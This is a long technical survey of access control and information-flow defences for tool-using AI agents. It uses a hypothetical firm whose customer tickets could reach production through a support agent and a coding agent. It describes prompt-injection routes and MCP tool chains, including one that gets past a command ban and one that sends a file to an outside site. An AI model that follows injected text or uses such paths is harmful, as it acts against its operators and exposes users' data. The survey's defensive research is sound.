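| Each tool does only what its description says | The tool that writes issues also emails everyone following the issue | The tool's code and a record of its network traffic |
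| The data that the policy relies on is correct | Someone puts the wrong system in a group | A log of changes to groups and customer attributes |

AWS says that AgentCore enforces policy on all tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so it misses any call that takes another route, as a gateway's log does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies complete mediation, an older security principle that requires every access to be checked at the point of use, rather than relying on a broad credential issued at the start. A coding agent with an unrestricted command line could bypass these checks by connecting to a system directly.

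Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. AgentCore now accepts a second language, Dogwood, for such cases. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can require an approval earlier in the same session, limit how often an action runs, or use a score from a prompt-attack detector. The theorem about Cedar does not automatically extend to these rules, and a rule that depends on a detector can make the wrong decision if the detector's score is wrong.

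The firm's policy F-1 requires an engineer to approve each exact production change in advance. To enforce it in Cedar, the firm would have to supply the approved grant with the request, from a source the coding agent cannot alter.

### From ordinary language to a policy

The solver checks a policy against a requirement that someone has already written in logic, but it cannot prove that the requirement matches what the firm meant.

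Administrators of AgentCore can describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts the Cedar policy from it. The service then checks the draft. The checks catch obviously wrong rules, such as one that applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum, or one that allows every discount, but they can miss a plausible rule with the wrong meaning.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated policies are wrong. They gave a model 200 written requirements and withheld the correct policy for each. When the model wrote the policy directly, it permitted exactly the right requests in 66% of cases. The AutoCedar system reached 89% with the same model. AutoCedar splits each requirement into small statements, which a person or another model approves, and uses them to compute what the policy must allow and refuse. The model then writes a policy and revises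 it using counterexamples from the solver until it meets those conditions. AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, but 19 of the resulting policies still permitted the wrong set of requests. These policies passed every check because the conditions they were checked against were wrong or incomplete.

In one of their examples, a musician's requirements say that band members may download the tracks on an album. If the schema gives each user a role called "band member", the rule lets members of any band download the tracks. No later check can detect this mistake, because all of them use the same schema. The reviewer has to notice it before anyone writes the policy.

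Mondl and colleagues also combined proof with judgement. They translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, using a program to check the syntax and look for contradictions, and a language model to judge whether the rules matched the original meaning. They then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks by agents that already had hand-written safeguards. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as a sign that their rules cover more of the written policy. But a policy that refused every write would have blocked all 86, and they did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

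### Permitted access and needed access

Even a policy that exactly matches the firm's intent may permit more than the agent's work requires. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure this excess by testing a defence, meaning any layer that decides whether a tool call may run, on calls that the agent never made. They use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks that researchers run with and without injected instructions. In one task, the agent has to increase a standing rent payment, and the defence is also tested on a call that would redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a policy that lists only tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

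They call the main score over-privilege leakage:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of unneeded calls presented)

The weights reflect possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or a third party. Suppose the support agent's policy faces three unneeded calls: reading an irrelevant ticket (weight 1), writing a removable issue in a partner's tracker (3), and emailing customer records to a stranger (27). If it allows the first two of the three, its leakage is only 4 ÷ 31, or about 0.13. Sharma and colleagues also report the share of needed calls that are allowed, because a defence that refused every call would get a perfect leakage score.

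The researchers tested five defences, including the Auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Two had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the slightly tighter one's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 37 percentage points higher. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. The scores also depended on which model made the decisions, and changed when the researchers asked the same questions again, so an auditor should be wary of a single measurement of a defence that relies on a model's judgement.

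### Permissions for a single task

An agent needs less access for one task than for its whole job, so a system could set permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this on 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Fixed limits set what each department may ever use. A small language model then reads the task description and chooses which of 15 permissions to grant.

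Noyan weighted each permission by risk and compared the system with one that grants every permission. The department limits removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. These figures include the removal of permissions that the system should have granted, and 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, withheld a needed permission from only 11 tasks, but it granted an unneeded one in 42, compared with 23 for the smaller model. Neither model, at any setting, met the deployment standard Noyan had set before the experiment, which required a precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a needed permission.

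*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which frontier models inferring an agent's permissions left out some that the agent needed and granted others that it didn't. Making such a model more cautious may reduce the number of unneeded permissions it grants, but is likely to make it withhold more of the needed ones.

Noyan treats the classifier as trusted, but notes that it will grant too many permissions if an attacker has influenced the task description. The support agent's task description is largely the customer's ticket, so a hostile customer could influence which permissions the agent receives. A fixed policy gives the agent more access than most tickets require, but customers cannot change it.

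### Checking how rules interact

In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a policy engine outside the model checks each proposed call and, if the call passes, signs a short-lived token that permits one action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and can be used once. The policy can require an agent to hold certain permissions before it receives another, and can prohibit it from holding certain permissions together in one session.

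Rules of this kind can conflict, so AgentCap analyses the whole policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, which form 28 pairs, it found six prohibited pairs and no way to combine access to sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rules about prerequisites and prohibited combinations contradicted each other. The researchers corrected a similar fault in a banking policy with 11 permissions and 55 pairs. The analyser then found nine prohibited pairs and confirmed that all six of the bank's declared workflows could still run.

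The analysis is coarser than Cedar's, because it checks which permissions an agent can hold together but does not cover every value of every argument. It would also flag the firm's support agent, which reads the customer database and sends email. The firm could not simply prohibit that pair of permissions, because the agent needs both to answer tickets.

AgentCap cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Under Progent, a system in which a model writes the rules for each task, GPT-4o completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate arguments that the rule-writing model had not anticipated.

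Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to influence the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others succeeded because the policy's author had not protected a sensitive argument or had not labelled a field that could contain hostile text. AgentCap enforced these policies as written, and its analyser does not yet look for such gaps.

### Finding excess permissions in a configuration

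An auditor who has only an agent's configuration might want a program to flag the permissions the agent doesn't need. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs on 1,187 configurations using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged permissions that are excess) with recall (the share of excess permissions that are flagged). A perfect score is 1.

Flagging every permission, which guarantees perfect recall, scored 0.601. A scanner that combines five simple rules did only slightly better, at 0.654. It found 91% of the excess permissions, which together with its score implies that about 51% of its warnings were correct. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, a language model scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648.

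These overall scores hide large differences between the six sources, which Zhao reports separately.

| Source of configurations | How the researchers identified excess permissions | Flag everything | Rule scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Language models judged them | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Language models judged them | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | Language models judged them | 0.654 | 0.644 |
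| InjecAgent | They relabelled existing lists of tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | The agent did not use them in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | They added the excess deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 |

For MCP servers and SWE-agent, flagging everything would have worked slightly better than using the scanner. The scanner's best result, on InjecAgent, is also its least trustworthy, because the permission a task needs always comes first in those configurations, so a rule that looks only at list order gets a perfect score. Buyers should therefore ask how a scanner performs on configurations like theirs.

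### Why "unused" does not mean "unneeded"

In the SWE-agent labels, a permission counts as excess if the agent did not use it in a recorded run. Firms could trim permissions the same way, keeping those that appear in the logs and removing the rest. Mondl and colleagues cite research on learning policies from agents' past runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a permission's absence from one run does not prove that the task never needs it.

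Suppose one ticket in 1,000 requires the support agent to look up a closed account, and the agent handles 500 tickets in November. If tickets arrive independently, the chance that none of them needs the lookup is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The firm would then probably remove a permission that the agent will need later. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such ticket, it would have to watch about 3,000 tickets. Even then, it might miss a seasonal task.

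A policy learned from logs can also be too permissive, because it may allow calls that the agent made by mistake or because of an attack. It is safer to use the logs to list unused permissions and ask the people responsible for the work what each one is for. Before removing any, the firm can compare the old and new policies in Cedar to see which kinds of request the agent could no longer make.

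## Access that arises when tools and agents are combined

The Cedar check established what the imaginary firm's support agent has permission to do, but not what it can cause through the coding agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one action by an agent may affect other tools, agents and outside services. They argue that evaluations should cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour.

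### Following a ticket through the firm

An auditor can look for such effects by turning the access list into a graph. Its nodes are the firm's five systems and two agents. An arrow runs from a system to each agent that reads it, and from an agent to each system it can write to, so the arrows point the way that text can travel. The firm's list gives six of them:

- customer tickets → support agent
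- customer database → support agent
- support agent → email
- support agent → issue tracker
- issue tracker → coding agent
- coding agent → production configuration

To find everything that a ticket can influence, the auditor starts at the tickets and keeps adding whatever the arrows lead to.

| Step | Newly reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer tickets | Starting point |
| 1 | Support agent | It reads tickets |
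| 2 | Email, issue tracker | The support agent writes to both |
| 3 | Coding agent | It reads the issue tracker |
| 4 | Production configuration | The coding agent changes it |
| 5 | Nothing | The search ends |

The support agent's own permissions take a ticket only to step 2, but production comes at step 4. Every line of the access list is accurate, and the list understates access only if someone reads it as covering everything the support agent can affect.

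Running the same search from the customer database shows where private data could go. The search reaches the support agent, email, the issue tracker, the coding agent and finally the production configuration, so a customer's home address could end up in a settings file. Customer data can reach the coding agent even though the access list gives that agent no access to the customer database.

A path still means only "maybe", since either agent might ignore the hostile text.

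### Why a missing path is a proof

The search from the tickets never reaches the customer database, because no arrow leads into it. If the graph is complete, this proves that text in a ticket cannot alter a customer's record.

To see why, compare two runs of the firm's systems that start out identical except for the text of one ticket. Let R be the set of nodes that the search reached, including the tickets.

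1. At the start, everything outside R is the same in both runs.
2. A node outside R changes only in response to its own contents and whatever arrives along its incoming arrows.
3. None of those arrows starts inside R, because the search would have followed it and added the node to R.
4. The node therefore receives the same input in both runs and ends up in the same state. This holds at every later moment too.

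Language models generate output with some randomness, so the comparison has to use the same random draws in both runs. The result is a form of noninterference, which means that changing one input never changes what a given part of the system receives.

The proof does not depend on how a model behaves inside R. Even if an attacker controlled the support agent completely, the customer database would still be out of reach, as long as the arrows stayed the same.

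*SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between agents' permissions and the trust they deserve, is more pessimistic about analysing agents in advance. It argues that agents with memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting whether an agent will take a particular action is equivalent to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The survey concludes that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand, which goes too far. Real agents have limited memory and running time, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, although predicting their behaviour exhaustively would still be hopeless. The firm also doesn't need to predict an agent's behaviour to know that the agent cannot write through a connection it lacks.

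### Removing an arrow

If the firm withdraws the support agent's permission to write issues, the search from the tickets reaches only the support agent and then email. No ticket can then change the production configuration, whatever either model does. The firm could also have cut the path elsewhere.

| Arrow removed | What a ticket can still reach | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent → issue tracker | Support agent, email | An engineer has to write up faults from tickets |
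| Issue tracker → coding agent | Support agent, email, issue tracker | The coding agent stops picking up issues, including those that engineers write |
| Coding agent → production configuration | Support agent, email, issue tracker, coding agent | An engineer has to apply every change |

A more detailed graph can save some of this work. If the tracker has two queues, the support agent can write to one while the coding agent reads only the other, which engineers fill. The software then cannot move tickets past the first queue. But an engineer who copies an issue across without reading it carefully restores the path, so the proof covers only what the software can do without people.

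None of these cuts proves the other half of the propagation claim, that a ticket cannot cause customer records to reach the wrong person. The path from the customer database through the support agent to email has to stay so that the agent can answer tickets. To prove this half, the firm would need a finer method, such as label tracking, which lets some data travel along a path and blocks the rest.

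The proof holds only if the list of arrows is complete, and some arrows are easy to miss. The parcel lookup adds one from the support agent to the delivery company and another back, which makes the company's replies a second untrusted source. A shared folder would connect the two agents even without the tracker. If the agents share a quota for model calls, a large number of tickets could delay the coding agent, which is also a form of influence. Logs can reveal a missing arrow, but they cannot prove that none are missing.

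### When permissions can change

The proof also assumes that nothing inside R can add an arrow, for instance by granting itself or another agent a new permission. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses the term "safety problem" for the question of whether permissions can spread in this way.

Their model is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present, then performs simple operations such as adding a right or creating a file. The system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

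Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, but nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants "read" requires the granter to have it already, so nobody can ever obtain it. The "own" right can spread, because Alice can create a new file and become its owner.

A person can settle this case by inspection, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can settle every case. Their proof represents a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, in the table. Rights in the cells represent its memory contents, commands carry out its steps, and new rows add memory. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so a program that always solved the safety problem would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

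The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe, and some restricted kinds of system are always decidable.

| Kind of system | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Access matrix with general commands | No |
| Access matrix in which each command performs one operation | Yes, but no known method is fast in every case |
| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system of rules for taking and granting rights | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |
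| Graph-based access control with a fixed pool of users and resources, and one operation per command | Yes, but no known method is fast in every case |
| Permissions that nobody can change during the period | Yes, by the search used on the ticket |

Harrison and colleagues called their decidable case, which allows one operation per command, "not terribly realistic". Creating a file and becoming its owner are two operations, so no single command could do both. Tripunitara and Li later found that the proof for this case wrongly ignored commands that delete things, but they repaired it and the result stands. The linear-time system dates from the same year as Harrison and colleagues' paper, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer-security textbook.

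The graph-based model is closer to modern practice. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied a standard in which a user has access to a resource if a suitable path joins them, and commands can add or remove links. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination of links. With 30 possible links that can conflict, it considers at most about 69,000 combinations instead of over a billion. But rules that stop one person from holding two roles, such as preparing and authorising paychecks, push it close to its worst case. These safeguards are common, so a firm that separates duties carefully may find its permissions harder to analyse.

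The firm's two agents fit the last row of the table. They hold fixed grants and have no tool for issuing new ones, so a graph search is enough until an administrator changes something. A deployment in which agents start other agents, install MCP servers or pass on credentials is closer to the general case, because the access table can gain new rows without limit. If the firm caps the number of agents and tools, the number of possible access tables is finite and a program can in principle check them all, though perhaps too slowly to be useful.

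Rules that depend on an agent's earlier calls have a similar limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can rise, fall and be compared with zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. The question is decidable for a more restricted language, which can still require authentication before access, limit the number of messages to each recipient, or forbid sending after someone withdraws permission.

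Even a verdict of "safe" would not protect the firm from a hostile ticket. The support agent never acquires a right to the production configuration, so the access matrix does not change. The ticket takes effect through a right that the coding agent legitimately holds. Harrison and colleagues show how to represent indirect reading as an extra right, but an analyst must know that the indirect route exists before adding that right.

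### Least autonomy

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that firms also need to limit what an agent can bring about through other agents.

One of Parisel's reasons is composition, meaning that an agent's reach depends on the agents it can influence as well as on its own permissions, as the ticket example shows. The other is gatekeeping, where an agent cannot touch sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. Suppose the firm replaces the engineer who approves production changes with a reviewing agent, which reads the coding agent's explanation of each change. The reviewer looks harmless on an access list because it has no permission over production. But text from a ticket can pass through the coding agent into the explanation and influence both the request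 and its approval.

In Parisel's graph the nodes are agents, and an arrow runs from U to V if U can write something that V reads. If two agents communicate directly, the arrow runs both ways, because even a one-way request usually brings back a reply. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions together with those of every agent it can reach:

effective autonomy of U = all actions of U and of every agent reachable from U

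For the support agent, this adds reading issues and changing the production configuration to the permissions on its list. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a limit the firm has set.
- The firm has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No agent can influence its own approver or an agent whose access it approves, and no chain of influence brings together domains that the firm wants to keep separate.

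The distance between two actions depends on where their systems sit in the organisation:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both systems, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the systems are. In Parisel's worked example, F is 1.75 for the most distant pairs. Two systems within Finance are then about 0.055 apart, and a Finance system and an Engineering system are about 0.219 apart.

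The firm also chooses a threshold, and the graph drops any arrow that scores below it. Dropping arrows makes a large graph easier to review but invalidates the no-path proof. In the worked example, an approving agent writes its decisions to a queue that the requesting agent reads. Parisel calls this connection genuine, but the graph omits it because it scores about 0.014 against a threshold of 0.219.

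The imaginary firm could lose its most important arrow in the same way. The score for a shared system is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. On the firm's list, the coding agent can change the production configuration but not read it, so production does not count towards the score. If email and the issue tracker belong to one department at the same depth as Finance, the arrow between the two agents scores at most 0.0625. The threshold would remove that arrow, and the analysis would then miss the route to production. A proof needs a threshold of zero, which keeps every arrow.

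Parisel presents the method as a way to find configurations that deserve review, and does not claim to prove noninterference. The model leaves out time and the order of actions, and it depends on an accurate list of systems, permissions and approval powers. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented organisation with ten agents, so there is no evidence yet of how many useful warnings it would give a real one. Requiring someone to approve every arrow is valuable even without the scores, because the firm would have to decide whether the support agent should influence the coding agent at all.

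### Chains of tools within one server

An access list also assumes that each tool does only what its description suggests, and that harmless tools stay harmless when an agent combines them. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on public code, using 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools collected between April and July 2025.

The program SCAN-MCP locates the code behind each tool. A language model then identifies where outside data can enter and which sensitive operations the tool performs. For every ordered pair of tools in a server, the model also assesses whether the first could pass data to the second, for example through a file that the first writes and the second opens. Fixed rules keep only chains of at most four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation.

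SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 described chains. In each report, the model drafts a test and predicts its effect, but nobody has run the test. To find out how often the predictions were right, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and checked all 150 reports about them on isolated virtual machines.

| Type of report | Reports in the sample | Confirmed |
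|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 150 | 124 (83%) |

In one confirmed case, a file-writing tool made it possible to get past another tool's ban on dangerous commands. In another, three browser tools together could send a file from the user's computer to an outside website. The researchers also ran the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains alone, from the same starting state, and the harmful effect never occurred, so testing those tools one at a time would have missed every chain.

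The 95% figure may not hold for all 8,422 chain reports. The sample had only 20 chains, several from the same servers, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends down to about 75%. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. The 8,422 reports also include near-duplicates, and grouping similar reports leaves 6,848 chains. A firmer finding is that nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain.

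That figure is probably too low, because SCAN-MCP misses some flaws. Turning off its filters led to 44 more confirmed flaws in the same 100 servers, eight of them chains. SCAN-MCP also excluded about 11% of all tools because it could not match them to their code. A scan that finds nothing therefore cannot support a claim that no path exists.

The analysts who confirmed the chains called the tools directly, without a model choosing the calls. This showed that the paths exist, which is what an arrow in the access graph represents. The analysts did not measure how often hostile text would lead an agent to follow them.

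### Tools that do more than their descriptions suggest

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, followed data through MCP servers in both directions. A call's arguments may reach a sensitive operation, and a tool's result may expose private data or bring outside text into the model's input. The flow back from the tool is easy to miss in an access list, because a tool listed as "search" also lets anyone who wrote a page it finds get text to the agent.

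Their program, MCP-BiFlow, examined 15,452 code repositories and found 549 groups of candidate flaws in 424 servers. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers, and 111 of the paths involved running code. In the first round of review, 122 of the 216 rejections were made because outsiders had less control than the program assumed. Hou and colleagues caution that the gap between candidates and confirmed paths also reflects their strict standards for disclosure, so it does not directly measure the program's accuracy.

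In one confirmed flaw, a text editor's tool for viewing files could run commands on the host machine. An access list would describe the tool as reading files, but in the graph it needs arrows to everything the server's account can change. Another server downloaded public security reports and ran part of the reply as code, so an outside website could affect the machine without any model following an instruction.

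MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws, while the best of four existing scanners found 11. In eight of the 32, content returned to the agent's side could contribute to a later harmful operation. An auditor who checks only what agents send to tools would miss that returned content.

### Servers that act for any caller

An MCP server often holds its own credentials for the service behind it, such as a company's messaging account. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that many servers get approval once and then reuse it for every later call, whoever makes it. They call this caller identity confusion. The messaging service receives valid credentials each time and cannot tell the callers apart.

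The researchers analysed the code of 6,137 servers and made test calls in some cases where the code was ambiguous. They flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, for lacking authorization or reusing it without tying it to the caller. The share may be higher, because the breakdown by category lists only 2,554 servers as secure, leaving 737 in neither group. Popular servers were no safer, as only 35% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub counted as secure.

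A flagged server may not be open to attack. In a manual evaluation, the part of the program that detects authorization missed 8% of cases in Python and 10% in JavaScript and TypeScript, and a missed check can make a secure server look insecure. An attacker must also be able to reach the server, which may be impossible if it accepts calls only from the program that started it. In a separate analysis of 87 popular projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Others had already reported similar flaws in two of the eight.

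This problem could invalidate the firm's proof. Suppose the coding agent changes production through an MCP server that holds the credentials, and the support agent can reach the same server over the network. The support agent has no grant for production, but if the server accepts requests from any caller, the graph gains an arrow from the support agent directly to the production configuration. Even after the firm removes the support agent's access to the issue tracker, a ticket can reach production in two steps. To remove the new arrow, the firm must either make the server check each caller's own grant or block the support agent's connection to it.

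### Chains across several servers

The three studies count different things, and their totals are not comparable.

| Study | Servers or repositories | Program's findings | What people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | 27,123 reports, including 8,422 chains within single servers | 124 of 150 reports from 100 servers |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 549 groups of candidates | 118 paths in 87 servers |
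| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 | 2,846 servers with insecure authorization | Eight flawed projects in a separate group of 87 |

None of these programs would have found the firm's path from a ticket to production, which runs through two agents and several systems. Zha and colleagues deliberately left out chains that cross from one server to another. Tools on different servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which makes a large study harder to run and repeat.

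Links between tools on different servers may greatly outnumber those within servers. An agent connected to five servers with ten tools each has 2,450 ordered pairs of tools, and 2,000 of them join tools on different servers. At the price Zha and colleagues measured, about $0.0004 a pair, a language model could assess all the pairs for roughly a dollar. It would still need information about how the firm has connected the servers. The same two servers may share a folder at one firm and run on separate machines at another, with identical public code. An auditor therefore has to look for these links in the firm's own grants, network rules and shared storage, and find out who can call each server that holds credentials.

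## Proofs based on tracking untrusted data

The access graph could not prove that customer records reach only the right customer, because the firm needs the path from its database to email. Information-flow control keeps that path open but restricts which data can pass through it. The system labels each piece of data, carries the label through every step, and checks it at each sink. A sink is a tool call whose effect matters for security, such as sending an email or changing a production system.

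### How labels combine

The simplest labels record a piece of data's integrity (trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it) and its confidentiality (public or secret, depending on who may read it). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label for each property, so text based on a trusted record and an untrusted ticket is untrusted. Researchers call this operation the join and write it ⊔.

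Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also use finer labels that name people. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data, and the join keeps only the names on both lists:

{Ana, support team} ⊔ {Ben, support team} = {support team}

An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and there the join keeps every name from either list.

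Any part of a language model's input can affect its reply, and it is hard to tell which parts did. Costa and colleagues therefore label each reply with the join of the labels on everything the model read. Once an untrusted ticket enters a conversation, every later reply is labelled untrusted, even if the ticket did not affect it.

They describe two checks at a sink. One allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Under the second check, an injected instruction can still steer the agent, but it cannot make the agent send the data to anyone who is not on the list.

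### One ticket and two emails

Suppose Ana's ticket complains about an invoice and asks for a reply at an address that is not in her customer record. The data in the support agent's run then carry these labels:

| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's customer number, taken from her login | trusted | Ana, support team |
| 2 | Text of the ticket | untrusted | Ana, support team |
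| 3 | Ana's record, looked up by customer number | trusted | Ana, support team |
| 4 | Reply that a model drafts from the ticket and the record | untrusted | Ana, support team |
| 5 | Address that a model extracts from the ticket | untrusted | Ana, support team |

Under the firm's email rule, the decision to send and the recipient's address must both be trusted, and every recipient must be permitted to read the body. The body may be untrusted, since a useful reply depends on what the customer wrote.

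The check lets the agent send the draft to the address in Ana's record. It blocks the agent from sending the same draft to the address from the ticket, because that address is untrusted and its owner is not a permitted reader. The check would block that email even if the address really were Ana's work account, and somebody would then have to confirm it.

### A planner that never reads the ticket

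If a single model handled the whole ticket, the check would block both emails. The model would have read the untrusted text, so even its decision to write to Ana's recorded address would be untrusted. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern to avoid this. A planning model chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context allows more flexible rules.

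The support agent's plan might have four steps:

1. Read the ticket and store its text in a variable.
2. Look up the customer whose login opened the ticket.
3. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the text and the record, and store the draft in a second variable.
4. Email the draft to the address in the record.

The planner refers to the two variables by name and never receives their contents. The ticket can change the wording of the draft, but it cannot add a fifth step or change the address.

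Sometimes the next step depends on the untrusted text, as when the support agent should write an issue only if the ticket reports a fault. Costa and colleagues handle this by having the quarantined model answer yes or no and showing the planner only that answer, which limits the ticket's influence on the plan to one bit. This does not help when the untrusted text specifies the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says the pattern cannot solve such tasks.

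Fixing the steps also does not protect the data that passes through them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models a two-model agent without labels, in which an attacker's answer, computed from secrets, reaches a call that was already in the plan. In the firm's parcel lookup, if the quarantined model extracts the tracking number from the ticket and has also read Ana's record, a hostile ticket could make it return her home address instead. Labels would block that call because the delivery company is not a permitted reader. They would also block a genuine tracking number extracted the same way, so the firm should take the number from its own order records, where it can list the delivery company as a reader of that field.

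### Noninterference for programs that use a language model

If the labels are right, changing untrusted text never changes anything labelled trusted. This property is called noninterference. It held for the customer database because there was no path, but now it has to hold where a path exists.

Write x ∼ₙ y if the inputs x and y look identical to an observer who sees only data whose labels are at or below level n. A program P that always gives the same output for the same input satisfies noninterference if, for every n, x and y:

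x ∼ₙ y implies P(x) ∼ₙ P(y)

For an observer of trusted data, x and y might contain the same request and database but different ticket texts. Everything that P labels trusted must then be the same in both cases. For an observer of public data, the formula means that secrets never affect public outputs.

Even complete logs could not settle a comparison between two versions of a ticket, and randomness makes it harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that for a language model the comparison is between probability distributions, and a finite set of observations cannot settle it for everything an attacker might write.

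With a language model inside it, P produces a distribution over outcomes. Some runs never finish, and the check at a sink stops others, possibly because of something in the untrusted text. Requiring the observer's distribution to be exactly the same for x and y would therefore require the chance of stopping to be the same too.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, therefore ask only that the two distributions be compatible. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with the observer seeing outcome q. They are compatible if there is a third set of probabilities, ω, such that:

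μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and the ω(q) add up to at most 1

Suppose the support agent chooses between two reply templates, and the choice is labelled trusted. These invented figures show how often the agent picks each template for three versions of a ticket.

| Outcome | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund due" template | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "No refund due" template | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
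| The run stops without an email | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A and B are compatible because 0.6 and 0.4 cover both and add up to 1. The difference between them could come entirely from which runs stopped. Covering both A and C would take 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3, so the ticket's text must have influenced the choice.

This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It permits a small leak, since an observer may learn something from seeing that a run stopped. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two distributions, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability, is at most the average chance of not finishing. For A and B, the difference and the average chance are both 0.1. If every run finishes, the distributions must be equal, so nothing leaks.

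### What CaMeL and FIDES track

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the two-model design with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the mechanism. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and attaches a label to every value. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, keeps the usual loop in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time.

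| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Where untrusted data goes | Into the program's variables | Into a variable, if showing it would change the planner's label |
| What labels record | The sources of a value and who may read it | Trust, permitted readers and, optionally, the type of value, such as yes or no |
| Check at a sink | A Python function that runs at each tool call | A rule about the labels of the call and its arguments |
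| Theorem | None comparable to noninterference | Explicit secrecy, for a model that always gives the same reply to the same input |

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the effect that one particular sequence of steps has on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two databases contain the same public data before g, they also contain the same public data after it, whatever their secrets. This rules out copying a secret into a public place, but an observer can still learn secrets from which sequence the agent followed. For example, if the support agent contacts the delivery company only about customers who are behind on their payments, the company learns which customers are behind even though no message mentions payments.

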